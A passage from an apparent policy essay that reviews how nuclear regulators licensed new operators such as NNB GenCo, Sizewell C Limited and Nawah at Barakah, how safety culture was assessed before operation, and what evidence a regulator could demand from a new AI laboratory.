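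ONR and the company used the time to practise for hold points, which are steps at which work must stop until the regulator, or an independent function in the company, agrees that it may continue. The first real one would be the pouring of concrete that mattered to nuclear safety. In 2014 NNB GenCo rehearsed with what it called a shadow hold point, for the construction of a mock-up. According to ONR's *First Project Convergence Point at Hinkley Point C* (2014), the company set itself criteria beforehand, including some on staffing, competence, learning and the management of contractors. Its internal assurance teams, which check the rest of the company's work, also had to agree.

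The assurance teams withheld release of the hold point until colleagues had completed certain items. A newcomer's documents cannot demonstrate this kind of behaviour, and ONR counted it among the strengths of the process. The company had not reached the level it had expected on some of its criteria, but it released the hold point anyway so that staff could learn from building the mock-up. ONR thought this was appropriate, and it may well have been, since nothing dangerous depended on the mock-up. But a regulator would not want a company to get into the habit of releasing hold points with some criteria unmet. The rehearsal was also easier because delay mattered little, whereas at a real hold point the assurance teams might be holding up thousands of workers.

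By July 2014 the company had filled 84% of the posts it coded red and 89% of those it coded amber, the two classes ONR tracked. ONR considered these figures high and found no serious shortage for the work then under way. But NNB GenCo had revised its baseline when it cut back, so the percentages measure how well it had staffed a constrained project and are weak evidence of whether it could staff a full one. Despite the overall figures, ONR's specialists were concerned that the company seemed to have too few people in a few technical fields, including control systems and human factors, to oversee EDF's design work properly.

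ONR judged that NNB GenCo had a good nuclear safety culture, and attributed this partly to EDF. Many of the company's staff were on secondment from EDF's businesses in Britain and France, and had brought their habits with them. The company had also trained coaches to work with supervisors and construction workers, and run workshops for its contractors' managers. It had done less for its own office staff. The group leading its work on culture did not yet include some relevant departments, such as engineering and quality. ONR warned that the company would have to maintain its culture as it grew and came under more pressure to deliver.

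The same review listed other unfinished work. The company's system for learning from incidents and from other projects suited its current size but needed further development before large-scale construction. The company had a backlog of reports to review from Flamanville 3, the EPR that EDF was building in Normandy. It also lacked satisfactory arrangements for managing quality across the project. ONR had reservations about how small the company's internal assurance function was. ONR made no formal recommendations on these matters because its inspection plans already covered them.

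### What inspectors found on the building site

Construction has since gone ahead on a very large scale. ONR publishes short accounts of its inspections, with ratings. Green means the inspectors were broadly satisfied, and amber means ONR will seek improvement.

ONR's *Hinkley Point C* inspection report for July 2025 gives an amber rating to how NNB GenCo learned from incidents. Similar events were still recurring on the site, and the investigation reports that inspectors sampled did not identify root causes. Some investigators had not considered earlier, related incidents. The board had commissioned an independent review of the problem in 2024, and a quarter of the resulting actions were still open. The inspectors also found that the written arrangements had improved and that staff discussed the failings openly.

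NNB GenCo's ratings for 2026 are mixed. A February inspection of its quality function ended in another amber rating, according to ONR's *Hinkley Point C* report on the inspection. The function had enough qualified people and was doing its basic job, but the company did not have firm control over how the function was changing to meet future demands. In May, the company received green ratings for its management systems and for commissioning, the testing of the plant before it operates. According to ONR's *Hinkley Point C* report on that visit, the company had responded to earlier findings but would need to make its decisions more simply and clearly as commissioning increased.

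ONR has also taken formal action, usually against contractors:

- In December 2025 it served a fire enforcement notice on the joint venture doing the main civil engineering work, over shortfalls that included inadequate emergency lighting (ONR's *Fire enforcement notice served on Hinkley Point C contractor* (2025)).
- Five more contractors received notices after inspectors found too few emergency exits in one building and combustible material piled up on an escape staircase (ONR's *Fire enforcement notices served on Hinkley Point C contractors*).
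- In June 2026 it served improvement notices on the two civil engineering partners, after a panel used for moulding concrete fell about 29 metres and left a worker with serious injuries. It later extended the notices (ONR's *Extension of two improvement notices after Hinkley Point C incident* (2026)).

ONR has taken action against NNB GenCo itself. In February 2025 a crane operator doing routine checks found a failed pin joining two sections of a tower crane's mast, and cracking in the mast. The crane did not collapse. ONR served the company with an improvement notice over its monitoring and management of tower cranes, for which it was responsible as principal contractor (*NNB Generation Company (HPC) Limited served with improvement notice*, 2025). The company had complied by July, according to ONR's *NNB Generation Company (HPC) Ltd complies with Improvement Notice* (2025).

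In a more serious case, a site supervisor died in a construction incident in November 2022. ONR is prosecuting NNB GenCo and the two civil engineering partners for allegedly failing to plan, manage and monitor the work safely. All three have pleaded not guilty, and the trial will begin in January 2028, according to ONR's *Trial date set for Hinkley Point C fatality prosecution* (2026).

### Was the early judgement wrong?

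The later findings do not show that ONR should have refused the licence in 2012. They concern a huge building site that did not exist then, and most of the enforcement was about ordinary construction dangers. ONR said the falling panel posed no risk to nuclear safety. It is also hard to know how many notices to expect on a site of this size. The company still has not run a reactor, so nobody can yet say whether it will run one safely.

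Even so, the construction failings are relevant to what ONR assessed, because overseeing contractors is a large part of being an intelligent customer. A company that lets crane maintenance slip, or fails to notice that a contractor has blocked a fire escape, might also miss a bad weld.

A judgement that arrangements are adequate "for this stage" is hard to prove wrong, because any later failure can be blamed on a later stage. A fairer test is whether the arrangements ONR approved worked when the company first needed them. The procedure for reorganisations was tested in 2013, when NNB GenCo restructured itself to deliver the project and then shrank because the funding had not arrived. ONR followed both changes and found that the company had managed them well and kept its attention on nuclear safety. The financial assurances held up less well, because the owners delayed the funding, but the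 company cut its activity to match and ONR did not report any harm to safety. On this evidence, the 2012 judgement was right about what it covered, but almost all of the evidence comes from ONR, which had approved the arrangements.

I am more troubled by what happened after the 2014 warnings. ONR had identified learning and quality as unfinished more than a decade before it rated both amber. Its inspectors correctly saw where the company was likely to struggle, yet years of supervision with full legal powers did not bring these areas up to standard by the time the site needed them. A staged licence depends on the regulator turning such a warning into a requirement for the next stage. If the regulator only monitors the weakness, the company can carry it through one stage after another.

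The judgement about culture has aged in a similar way. In 2014 it described a fairly small company with many experienced people on loan from EDF. Most of the people who later worked on the site were contractors' employees who had never been part of EDF's culture. Even if ONR's finding was accurate, it could have been a poor guide to how these workers would behave.

### Why ONR held back the Sizewell C licence

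Sizewell C, in Suffolk, is largely a copy of Hinkley Point C. Its developer, now called Sizewell C Limited, applied for a licence in June 2020 and planned to reuse the reactor design, most of the suppliers and many of the management arrangements. In early 2022 it began "shadow working", running itself as though it already had a licence. It was in many ways better prepared than NNB GenCo had been. Inspectors found its training, intelligent-customer arrangements and internal assurance adequate for the stage it had reached.

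ONR nevertheless rated the company's organisational capability red and did not grant the licence. The two obstacles were that the company did not yet have secure rights to the land and that ONR had concerns about its shareholders' agreement. ONR's *Organisational Capability assessment of an application by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd* (2022) explains that the agreement gave control of key safety and security policies to a holding company, through which the investors owned the applicant. British law makes the licensee absolutely responsible for complying with its licence, and ONR was concerned that the holding company could influence the applicant's decisions without carrying that responsibility.

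The holding company had already shown that it could overrule the applicant. In April 2021 the applicant's board endorsed a plan to directly employ its staff, most of whom were on secondment from EDF. At the end of that year the holding company's board declined to support the plan, and it did not go ahead. No accident resulted, but the dispute concerned whether the future licensee would have its own safety staff.

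The applicant could not change the agreement alone, and said that any change would have to wait until the government decided whether to invest. In the meantime, it gave ONR seven written commitments, including promises to put its safety director on the board, review the board's membership and take control of the key policies. When the government invested in November 2022, the shareholders signed an interim agreement that gave the applicant control of its safety and security policies. ONR accepted a few months later that this solved the problem.

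ONR then reassessed only what had changed or what new information had called into question. The company had grown from about 250 people in 2022 to the equivalent of 655 full-time staff by December 2023, so at most 38% of the later staff could have been there for ONR's first assessment. The board was also very different. According to ONR's *Organisational capability proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024), inspectors observed three meetings, including one of the board, and interviewed directors. They found new problems: the quality function had been short of staff and had fallen behind on its work, and there were gaps in training and in the guidance for intelligent customers. ONR raised seven formal issues, and the company resolved all of them before the inspectors recommended a licence in April 2024, which ONR granted in May.

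ONR accepted some promises that the company had not yet fulfilled. In 2022 the company had committed to employing its key staff directly, but by early 2024 only its two managing directors had transferred, and it expected to finish moving its core safety staff by April 2025. ONR was satisfied partly because the secondment contract prevented EDF from recalling people. The company also relied on an EDF service organisation to cover 67 of its 323 nuclear baseline posts with the equivalent of 21 full-time staff. A regulator that looked only at the share of posts filled would miss how little staff time each of those posts received.

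The application took nearly four years, even though the station was a near-copy of one that ONR had already licensed. Ministers want the process to be quicker, and in September 2026 ONR and the Environment Agency told them how they were speeding it up, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). Reassessing only the changes saves time, provided that someone identifies all of them. ONR could read the shareholders' agreement in full before the company had operated anything. An AI regulator could read a start-up's agreement in the same way, to check whether its investors or parent company can overrule it on safety. It would have to check again whenever the ownership changed. In 2024 ONR was already discussing with Sizewell C Limited the permanent agreement that would replace the interim one when the main investors committed their money.

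## How did the United Arab Emirates license its first nuclear operator?

At Barakah, on the Gulf coast of Abu Dhabi, the operator, the regulator and the country were all new to nuclear power, whereas NNB GenCo was a new company with a regulator that had long experience of nuclear stations. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) created its regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), in September 2009. That December it set up a state company, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), to build and own a power station. Later that month, ENEC ordered four reactors from a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), as the UAE told the IAEA (2012).

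FANR was three months old when the state chose the reactors it would have to assess. It was legally independent, but refusing a licence would have meant rejecting reactors that its own government had agreed to buy for tens of billions of dollars.

### Ten years of permissions

FANR admitted ENEC in steps. These are the main ones, with dates from ENEC's *Regulatory Licenses*:

| Licence | Application | Grant | What it allowed |
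|---|---|---|---|
| Site selection | February 2010 | February 2010 | Screening and comparing possible sites |
| Site preparation | April 2010 | July 2010 | Roads, pipes and other work unrelated to nuclear safety |
| Limited construction | April 2010 | July 2010 | Manufacture of reactor vessels, steam generators, pumps and other parts |
| Construction, Units 1 and 2 | December 2010 | July 2012 | Building two reactors, but not running them |
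| Construction, Units 3 and 4 | March 2013 | September 2014 | Building two more |
| Operation, Unit 1 | March 2015 | February 2020 | Loading fuel, testing and running the reactor |

The reviews took longer as the licensed activities became riskier, from three months for road-building to 19 months for the first construction licence and nearly five years for the first operating licence. The limited construction licence let a Korean factory start making safety-related parts two years before FANR approved construction. If FANR had rejected the design, ENEC would have lost money, but nobody would have been in danger.

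Two FANR employees, Al Saadi and Winter (2019), explain in *Nuclear Security* that operation legally begins when fuel goes into the reactor. Until then a finished reactor can stand idle for years without any risk of a nuclear accident. An AI regulator would find it harder to draw such a line, because a model can be used or stolen as soon as its training ends.

### Borrowed experience

Barakah's reactors follow the design of South Korea's Shin Kori 3 and 4, which received a construction permit in 2008. The Korean regulator's technical institute gave FANR its safety evaluation of that plant. A new regulator that starts from an existing evaluation can put more effort into local differences, which at Barakah included hotter seawater, sandstorms and a different electricity grid.

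FANR still did its own large review before allowing construction. According to Nuclear Engineering International, more than 200 staff and outside experts spent over 150 person-years on it and asked ENEC almost 2,000 questions, some of them only to clarify the text. Seven technical organisations from five countries helped. FANR itself had 159 employees from 25 countries, and 54% of the employees were Emirati. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, FANR also made ENEC reassess the design, which led to several safety improvements.

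The operator also drew on foreign companies' experience. ENEC and KEPCO founded Nawah Energy Company in 2016 to run the station, with ENEC holding 82% and KEPCO 18%. ENEC had applied for the operating licence on Nawah's behalf in March 2015, before Nawah existed. Under an agreement with KEPCO's subsidiary Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, 400 Korean experts, including control-room operators, would support the station until 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *Agreement assures Korean expert support for UAE plant operations*. EDF agreed to provide engineering studies and training.

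KEPCO's stake gave it an interest in how the station ran after construction. It also meant that Nawah, like the developers of Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C, had to check the work of one of its own shareholders. The contracts dealt with part of this problem by specifying who was in charge at each stage. According to the IAEA, the contractor controlled each reactor until the owner took over at fuel loading, and kept the financial risk until a later milestone. Nawah had to review and approve critical steps such as changes in power.

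So much of this experience came from one country that a failing there could affect the supplier, the reference plant and the operators' training at once. This happened when South Korea discovered falsified safety documents for reactor parts. Six of the country's 23 reactors shut down between late 2012 and late 2013, and 100 people faced charges, according to Power Technology's *Divided opinion inside the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant*. ENEC said that none of the false documents concerned Barakah. But the energy newsletter MEES reported that the scandal halted work on the reference plant, which delayed the training of Barakah's operators. FANR's outside organisations gave it some protection against relying too heavily on Korean judgement. An AI regulator that borrowed all its tests and staff from one foreign institute or one leading laboratory would have the same weakness.

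### A finished reactor without certified operators

Unit 1 was supposed to start in 2017. That May, ENEC postponed the start to 2018, partly to allow time for international assessments and partly to improve the staff's proficiency (Dalton, 2017, *UAE Announces Delay To Barakah-1 Commissioning*). In March 2018 the president of South Korea and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi celebrated the reactor's completion, but it still could not start.

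That month, De Clercq reported in *Arab world's first nuclear reactor delayed again over training* that FANR had refused Nawah an operating licence. One source said the roughly 1,800 people Nawah had recruited for the first two reactors lacked nuclear experience. FANR said publicly only that it was still reviewing the application, so it is unclear whether it had formally rejected it or just declined to approve it yet.

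Two months later Nawah finished reviewing its own readiness and moved fuel loading to late 2019 or early 2020, and that date held. It said it needed the time to complete operator training and obtain approvals (World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training*). By March 2019 FANR had nearly finished reviewing the application documents but was still checking the construction and whether Nawah was ready as an organisation (World Nuclear News' *FANR in final stages of Barakah licensing process*).

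FANR certified the first 15 reactor operators in July 2019, 16 months after the reactor was completed. They had gone through a three-year programme, with training in the UAE, South Africa, South Korea and the United States (World Nuclear News' *First Barakah operators receive regulatory certification*). By January 2020 there were 72 certified operators. ENEC's factsheet *FANR, Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant, Unit 1 Operating License* lists 42 of them as Emirati, but its figures for the separate groups add up to 30 Emiratis and 42 foreigners. If the group figures are right, most of the operators certified for the Arab world's first nuclear station were foreigners.

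The Korean scandal may have caused much of the shortage of trained operators, so the two are not really rival explanations for the delay. Other work was also late. In May 2017 FANR rejected ENEC's assessment of how well the station could withstand an attack, because the assessment lacked the information FANR needed even to begin a review. ENEC did not complete its plans for responding to security incidents until December 2018.

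The reactor stood finished for 23 months before it received its licence. ENEC's owner, a rich state with other sources of electricity, could wait that long, and the delay was short compared with the reactor's planned 60-year life. A start-up whose frontier model sat idle for 23 months would probably lose most of the model's value and might run out of money. Its regulator would be under much more pressure to accept an organisation that was nearly ready.

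### What the visiting reviewers found

The UAE repeatedly invited outsiders to review its programme. In 2011, before FANR had licensed any construction, an IAEA mission listed "a strong safety culture" among the country's good practices. The team could not have seen how reactor operators behaved, because the country had no reactors yet.

The IAEA's mission of September and October 2017 had more to look at. Unit 1 was 96% complete, and 15 reviewers spent 18 days watching work and talking to staff. Their leader, Peter Tarren, said the team had observed a commitment to safety, according to the IAEA (2017). It also made ten recommendations and 11 suggestions. The most significant were these:

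- Managers should make sure that staff met their expectations where the work was done.
- The plant should oversee its maintenance contractors better.
- It should finish its programme for regularly testing equipment in good time.
- When the contractor changed the design, the plant should make sure that its procedures and training changed too.

The first of these is about the gap between what managers ask for and what people do, which the team treated as a leadership issue. The team was mostly complimentary about training, and praised the control-room simulators, a scheme for recognising earlier qualifications, and a leadership programme that helped staff of many nationalities work together. It did not include a shortage of trained operators among its most significant findings, yet seven months later Nawah gave operator training as a main reason for a long delay. Perhaps the programmes were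 good but too few people had completed them. A regulator that relied on such a review would need to ask separately how many people were ready.

The second mission, in mid-2018, reviewed the country's nuclear infrastructure as a whole. It advised the operator to finalise its preparations, and the country to settle its plans for managing radioactive waste and sustaining the programme in the long term. The team leader said that "some work remains to be done" (IAEA, 2018).

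In November 2019 a team from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), through which nuclear operators review one another, examined Unit 1. The team assessed operators' performance, maintenance, work management and emergency planning, and concluded that the unit was ready to start, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah unit ready for operation, WANO finds*. ENEC, itself a WANO member, announced the result in January 2020 without giving any recommendations on leadership, training or culture. MEES read the announcement as a public nudge to FANR. FANR issued the licence within three weeks, but it had already said it was aiming for the first quarter.

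None of these reviewers could stop the project. The government could ignore the 2018 mission's advice and ask the IAEA not to publish the report. Still, the 2017 team found weaknesses that ENEC had no obvious interest in advertising, and the start date moved by more than a year afterwards. Barakah's managers had asked the IAEA to return in about 18 months to check their progress. In September 2022, two years after the reactor started, the agency reported that the plant had fully addressed the 2017 findings (IAEA (2022)). Before start-up, it was mainly up to FANR to judge whether Nawah had corrected enough of them.

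### Start-up, and three more reactors

FANR issued the operating licence for Unit 1 on 17 February 2020. It had reviewed a 14,000-page application, carried out more than 185 inspections and requested about 2,000 further pieces of information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. These figures measure FANR's effort rather than Nawah's competence. More useful evidence about Nawah came late in the process, from the operators' certification, an inspection of the unit's readiness in October 2019 and a security exercise in November that simulated an attack on the plant.

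FANR licensed Nawah before all the preparations were finished. Al Saadi and Winter write that ENEC had completed six of the eight stages of its cyber security programme and would complete the others in 2020 and 2022. FANR planned to have inspectors at the plant around the clock while Nawah loaded the fuel and raised the power. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 7 August 2020 and reached the grid 12 days later, but commercial operation did not begin until 1 April 2021, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Barakah 1*. Nawah was still running tests under close supervision for more than a year after it got its licence.

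Each later reactor needed its own operating licence, even though ENEC had applied for the licences in pairs. FANR licensed Unit 2 in March 2021, Unit 3 in June 2022 and Unit 4 in November 2023. It reassessed Nawah's organisation each time, and carried out more than 120 inspections for Unit 3 alone (World Nuclear News' *Third Barakah unit receives operating licence*). This worked like a growth trigger, because Nawah could not operate another reactor until FANR had checked that it had enough capable staff.

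The later reviews could also draw on Nawah's track record, though it was very short at first. When FANR licensed Unit 2, Nawah had been running a reactor for seven months and had not yet begun commercial operation. By the time FANR licensed Unit 4, Nawah had three years' experience. FANR had also learned, and Emirati experts made up 90% of the team that reviewed Unit 4, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *UAE nuclear plant's Unit 4 receives operating licence*. That share doesn't measure the team's skill, but it suggests that FANR had become less dependent on borrowed staff.

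### The critics and the drone

Paul Dorfman, a British academic who chairs the Nuclear Consulting Group, criticised the reactor design for lacking a core catcher, a structure that holds molten fuel if it escapes from the reactor vessel. He also pointed to cracked concrete and faulty safety valves. ENEC told Power Technology that other features did the job of a core catcher, that the valves had passed their tests and that FANR had approved the concrete repairs. The US nuclear regulator certified the Korean design in 2019, which supports ENEC on the design but doesn't show how well the plant was built or run.

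In 2017 workers found grease leaking from the wall of Unit 3's containment building, which is meant to keep in radiation after an accident, and then discovered voids in the concrete. ENEC said it had officially notified the regulator, FANR, and kept it informed. But FANR's director general, Christer Viktorsson, conceded in November 2018 that the regulator had not been told at first, according to *Concrete cracks threaten smoothstart to a nuclearised Gulf* (Lowry, 2018), a critic's summary of reporting by the newsletter Energy Intelligence. Both accounts can be true if ENEC notified FANR late. ENEC made a public statement that December, after the Korean press had revealed the problem and journalists had spent weeks asking about it. FANR required repairs before it would license the unit. A regulator judging a newcomer's safety culture should probably give more weight to a delay like this than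 to the newcomer's own account of its values.

The government tended to answer doubts about safety by pointing to the reviews it had invited. In March 2019 its ambassador to the IAEA, Hamad Al Kaabi, said the UAE was not aware of any safety concerns and cited more than ten review missions (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE nuclear power* (2019)). Two years later Al Kaabi was both ambassador and deputy chairman of FANR, according to World Nuclear News' *UAE regulator issues second Barakah operating licence*. This was an awkward combination because a regulator needs to be independent of the programme's promoters, though it does not prove that FANR's decisions were biased.

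Dorfman had also warned that someone might attack the plant. In May 2026 a drone set fire to a generator outside the plant's inner perimeter, and Unit 3 lost its outside power supply. Emergency diesel generators took over, radiation stayed normal and nobody reported injuries. The head of the IAEA called the attack a "serious compromise of nuclear safety", according to Gulf Times' *UAE nuclear plant attack 'serious compromise of nuclear safety'* (2026). World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) reports that an IAEA team visited at the government's request and judged in October that the response had been effective, though it recommended better emergency arrangements and more resilient infrastructure. The response is better evidence of Nawah's competence than any review before start-up, because its staff had to handle a real emergency.

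## What can be observed of a safety culture before operation begins?

Nawah's staff dealt with the drone attack almost six years after their first reactor started. A licensing authority has to judge an organisation's habits much earlier, from what people do while they are still designing, hiring and building. The IAEA's *Safety Culture in Pre-operational Phases of Nuclear Power Plant Projects*, published in 2012, is a guide to this period, from the first feasibility study to the loading of fuel. It describes eight issues that can affect any organisation in a new project:

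- People who are new to nuclear work may not understand its risks, or may think that safety only means preventing injuries on site.
- Staff come from many countries, with different languages and customs.
- Companies promote people who are good at technical tasks and may be poor at leading others.
- Experienced staff are scarce, and projects compete for them.
- Each company has its own management system, and the systems have to fit together where work passes between companies.
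- Lessons from earlier projects are hard to find, partly because suppliers keep them confidential.
- Most methods of assessing safety culture suit operating plants, and big projects tend to measure cost, schedule and injuries instead.
- Information often fails to reach the people who need it in a form they can use.

### How building differs from operating

While an operating plant has a fairly stable staff who repeat much of their work, a construction project has a changing workforce spread over many employers. The Finnish reactor Olkiluoto 3 involved about 1,800 subcontractors, according to the IAEA.

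Builders also get quick feedback on cost and schedule but almost none on nuclear safety, because a bad weld may do no harm for decades. In one of the IAEA's examples, a new manufacturer of a threaded rod cut a groove at the end of the thread to give it a better finish. This is common engineering practice, but it made the rod thinner at that point, and the rod could have broken while the reactor was running. The IAEA uses the case to argue that companies must understand and agree on the effects of any design change.

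Good conduct during construction is evidence that people can resist schedule pressure when the danger is remote, but it is weaker evidence of how they will control a live hazard. It still matters because many of the staff later join the operating company and bring their habits with them.

### The methods and their blind spots

The IAEA divides safety culture into formal arrangements, what people do, and what they understand. A welder may have a correct specification but depart from it because nobody explained why it matters. An assessor who reads only the specification will miss this.

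Certificates have the same weakness as document review. In *Lessons for the next NPP projects, as learned from the Olkiluoto 3*, Laaksonen (2011), then head of the Finnish nuclear regulator, warned that audits alone are a poor way to judge a manufacturer and that certificates "do not always tell the real truth". He preferred to look at how a workshop was organised, what tools it had and what it had already made.

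Interviews can reveal whether staff understand their work, but managers may choose and coach the people interviewed. Short-term workers may be reluctant to criticise a company that could renew their contracts. An interviewer can reduce these problems by picking names from the payroll and asking why a rule exists as well as what it is.

An observer at a meeting can see whether people raise doubts and how their managers react, but can miss the real decision if it is made later and elsewhere. At Olkiluoto, according to Laaksonen, the supplier's head office sometimes overturned technical views that experts from all sides had agreed on in project meetings.

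Surveys reach more people. From 2009, the owner of Olkiluoto 3 surveyed site workers twice a year, asking 20 to 30 questions on topics such as schedule pressure and whether people felt safe to speak up. According to Koistinen (2023), *Follow up of safety culture during from construction to operation*, the company judged the answers by topic. It considered it a disaster if 10% of answers pointed to rule-breaking, but might tolerate 30% reporting poor communication. Such thresholds work badly in a small company. In a laboratory of 20 people, 10% is two people, who may suspect that their managers can guess who they are.

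Rehearsals show people doing the work, but the company usually chooses the date and the problem, and little depends on the result. This was true when NNB GenCo rehearsed a hold point on a mock-up.

Peer reviews before start-up combine several of these methods. Teams from WANO or the IAEA spend a few weeks at a plant shortly before it loads fuel. They read documents, interview staff and watch work, and WANO's reviewers also observe control-room crews on a simulator. The New Unit Assistance Industry Working Group's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guide for plant managers, advises them to set up a preparation team about 18 months ahead. This team organises self-assessments against the reviewers' criteria, holds sessions in which managers challenge the results, and studies the findings of earlier reviews elsewhere. A senior member of the plant's staff sits in on the reviewers' meetings.

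Much of this preparation is useful, since finding and fixing a fault before the visit makes the plant safer. But it also means that reviewers see the plant after its staff have practised at length for the visit. Reviewers can also miss important problems, as when the IAEA's team at Barakah praised operator training months before a shortage of trained operators delayed the start.

The IAEA recommends comparing the results of several methods. This helps if the methods have different weaknesses, but much less if the same managers write the documents, choose the interviewees and arrange the visit.

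### Olkiluoto 3

In 2005 the French company Areva and the German company Siemens began building Olkiluoto 3, the first reactor of the EPR design. Its owner, Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), had run two other reactors since 1980, but many of the firms doing the work had never built anything nuclear.

The first problem was with the concrete slab under the reactor building. Several organisations had specified and tested the mixture, and the regulator, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK), followed the process closely. During the pour, the builders changed the mixture, partly because the pumps kept clogging. *STUK's views on operating experiences from construction and commissioning phases of Olkiluoto* (Routamo, 2023) reports that TVO and STUK found out months later. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the inquiry stopped work for eight weeks, although nobody seriously doubted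 that the slab would meet the standards. The delay in reporting the change was more worrying than the change itself, because a later unreported change might have affected safety.

STUK investigated for four months in 2006 and found that Areva had often hired the lowest bidders, many of them without nuclear experience, and had not supervised them closely enough. The IAEA's summary of the causes also includes unrealistic schedules, poor reporting of problems, and staff who lacked the authority to control the work assigned to them. KHL's *Further reactor delays* (2008) quotes STUK's conclusion that Areva and Siemens "have not fully complied with expectations concerning a good safety culture".

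The investigation also showed the limits of inspection. A manufacturer had to recast four of the five forgings for the pressuriser, a vessel that controls the reactor's pressure, because a propeller in the manufacturer's cooling pond had not been turning. TVO, Areva and STUK had each surveyed the factory without noticing the propeller problem. The head of the investigation admitted that STUK had no systematic way to analyse such findings and their causes.

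TVO then put more effort into the site's culture. In 2008 it hired a multilingual coordinator who was constantly on site, and it started the surveys a year later. An IAEA review before start-up listed the plant's assessments of its suppliers' safety culture as a good practice. STUK decided that the plant and TVO met Finnish safety requirements, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator concludes Finnish EPR can operate safely*. The reactor, originally due to enter commercial operation in May 2009, has run steadily since March 2023.

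STUK's 2006 findings were a good guide to the project's later delays. They would have misled anyone judging whether TVO could become an acceptable operator of the new reactor, perhaps because TVO and STUK acted on them. Early findings are hard to test against later events because a warning can look mistaken if the regulator acted on it and the problem went away.

### Fennovoima

Fennovoima was a Finnish company planning its first reactor, at Hanhikivi. A subsidiary of the Russian state company Rosatom was to build it. In May 2014, STUK found in a preliminary assessment that the plant could meet Finnish requirements with some design changes, according to NS Energy's *STUK submits preliminary safety assessment for Fennovoima’s project* (2014). STUK also found that Fennovoima had to strengthen its organisation and leadership system to be ready for the construction licence, as Radio Canada International's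 *Safety watchdog issues warning on Finland nuclear project* (2014) reported.

Four years later Fennovoima had an elaborate safety culture programme. *Safety Culture Assurance in the Supply Chain of a NPP Construction Project* (Reiman and Viitanen, 2018) describes how the company graded its suppliers from A to D. The 19 suppliers in the top two grades had to write their own safety culture programmes. Those in grade A also had to appoint a coordinator, offer anonymous reporting and join a working group, which had met for 11 full days by March 2018. Reiman worked for Fennovoima, so this is the company's own account, but it is candid about what the programme could not do.

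In 2016–17 Fennovoima audited its five most important suppliers and recorded 11 breaches of requirements, 17 comments and 15 positive findings. Most of the criticisms concerned structures that were missing or used unsystematically, or too narrow a range of methods. Reiman and Viitanen acknowledge that audits rarely reveal the deeper levels of a culture. For example, the Russian suppliers set up the anonymous reporting channels that the contract required, which would have satisfied an auditor with a checklist, but the channels remained fairly ineffective because staff associated them with talking behind someone's back.

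STUK's verdict on the company was repeatedly delayed. The regulator postponed its safety assessment from 2017 to the end of 2018, according to The Barents Observer's *Delays over safety clearance, building permit for nuclear project in Finland* (2017). In 2018 Fennovoima still expected to start the plant in 2024. Okkonen's later company presentation, *Fennovoima’s Hanhikivi 1 Project*, gave a start date of 2028 and listed the supplier's engineering resources and design processes among the current risks. In May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Fennovoima cancelled the contract, blaming the supplier's delays and the risks added by the war, and then withdrew its licence application.

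STUK therefore never gave a final judgement on whether Fennovoima was fit to build a reactor. The project's end is not evidence that the culture programme failed, but it shows that a newcomer can spend years producing evidence about its culture while the project's main weakness is its supplier's ability to finish a design.

### Do such measures predict safety?

Two cases are too few to show whether early measures of culture predict accidents. Most of the statistical research covers organisations that are already operating. It usually relies on surveys of safety climate, which is how seriously staff believe their company takes safety. Survey scores typically have a correlation of between about −0.1 and −0.4 with accidents and injuries, so companies with better scores tend to have fewer accidents, but there are many exceptions.

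A correlation of −0.3 is less useful to a regulator than it may sound. If scores and accident rates both follow a normal distribution, the better-scoring of two randomly chosen companies will also have the lower accident rate about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The true relationship with risk may be stronger, because luck in accident counts weakens the measured correlation.

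It is also hard to tell whether a poor safety climate causes injuries or results from them. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of many studies and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. Staff who have seen colleagues hurt rate their company's safety lower. A new developer has had few accidents or none, so its staff may rate its safety highly for that reason alone.

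*Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared safety culture survey results with performance at American nuclear plants. Plants with better scores also performed better on several measures at the time, but the evidence for later performance was weaker. All the plants were already operating, and none had a major accident, so the study could not test whether scores predict one. The results give some reason to take culture seriously, but they don't justify requiring a minimum score in a licence application.

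Plain facts about a project may be a better guide than measurements of people's attitudes. In 1984 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied the quality problems of American reactor projects and listed conditions under which they might recur. The IAEA notes that these included a company building its first plant, a long gap in construction that leaves the industry short of experience, and growth so fast that it overwhelms companies and regulators. Two decades later, construction at Olkiluoto began after such a gap, and similar problems followed. Anyone could have checked for the gap in advance. Of the three conditions, fast growth most obviously applies to AI.

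### What an AI laboratory could show before its first frontier run

Unlike Fennovoima, a new AI laboratory will normally have some real operation to show before it trains a frontier model, because it will have trained smaller models with the same staff and many of the same tools. The table lists evidence that a licensing authority could ask for. It is a suggestion, not a summary of any law in force.

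| Early evidence | How a laboratory could fake it | A harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Filled safety posts with power to stop work | Give people the title while a founder can overrule them or they lack access to the controls | Check who holds the system permissions and have a post-holder stop a run |
| A rehearsed halt | Rehearse on a run nobody needs, with the best staff on duty | Let the regulator choose the run, the hour and the reason |
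| Incident reports from smaller models | Report trivial faults and leave out embarrassing ones | Compare the reports with training logs and staff messages that the inspector selects |
| A decision in which safety cost time | Describe a delay with another cause, such as late chips, as a safety decision | Read the schedule and the objections written before the decision |
| Staff who can explain their duties | Coach them with model answers | Choose the staff at random and give them an unfamiliar problem |

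The costly decision is probably the most informative of these. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of safe laboratories could document one, but only 20% of unsafe ones. If a regulator initially thought an applicant equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a genuine example would lower the probability that it was unsafe from 50% to 25%. That is a slightly larger reduction than ten clean releases produced in the earlier calculation.

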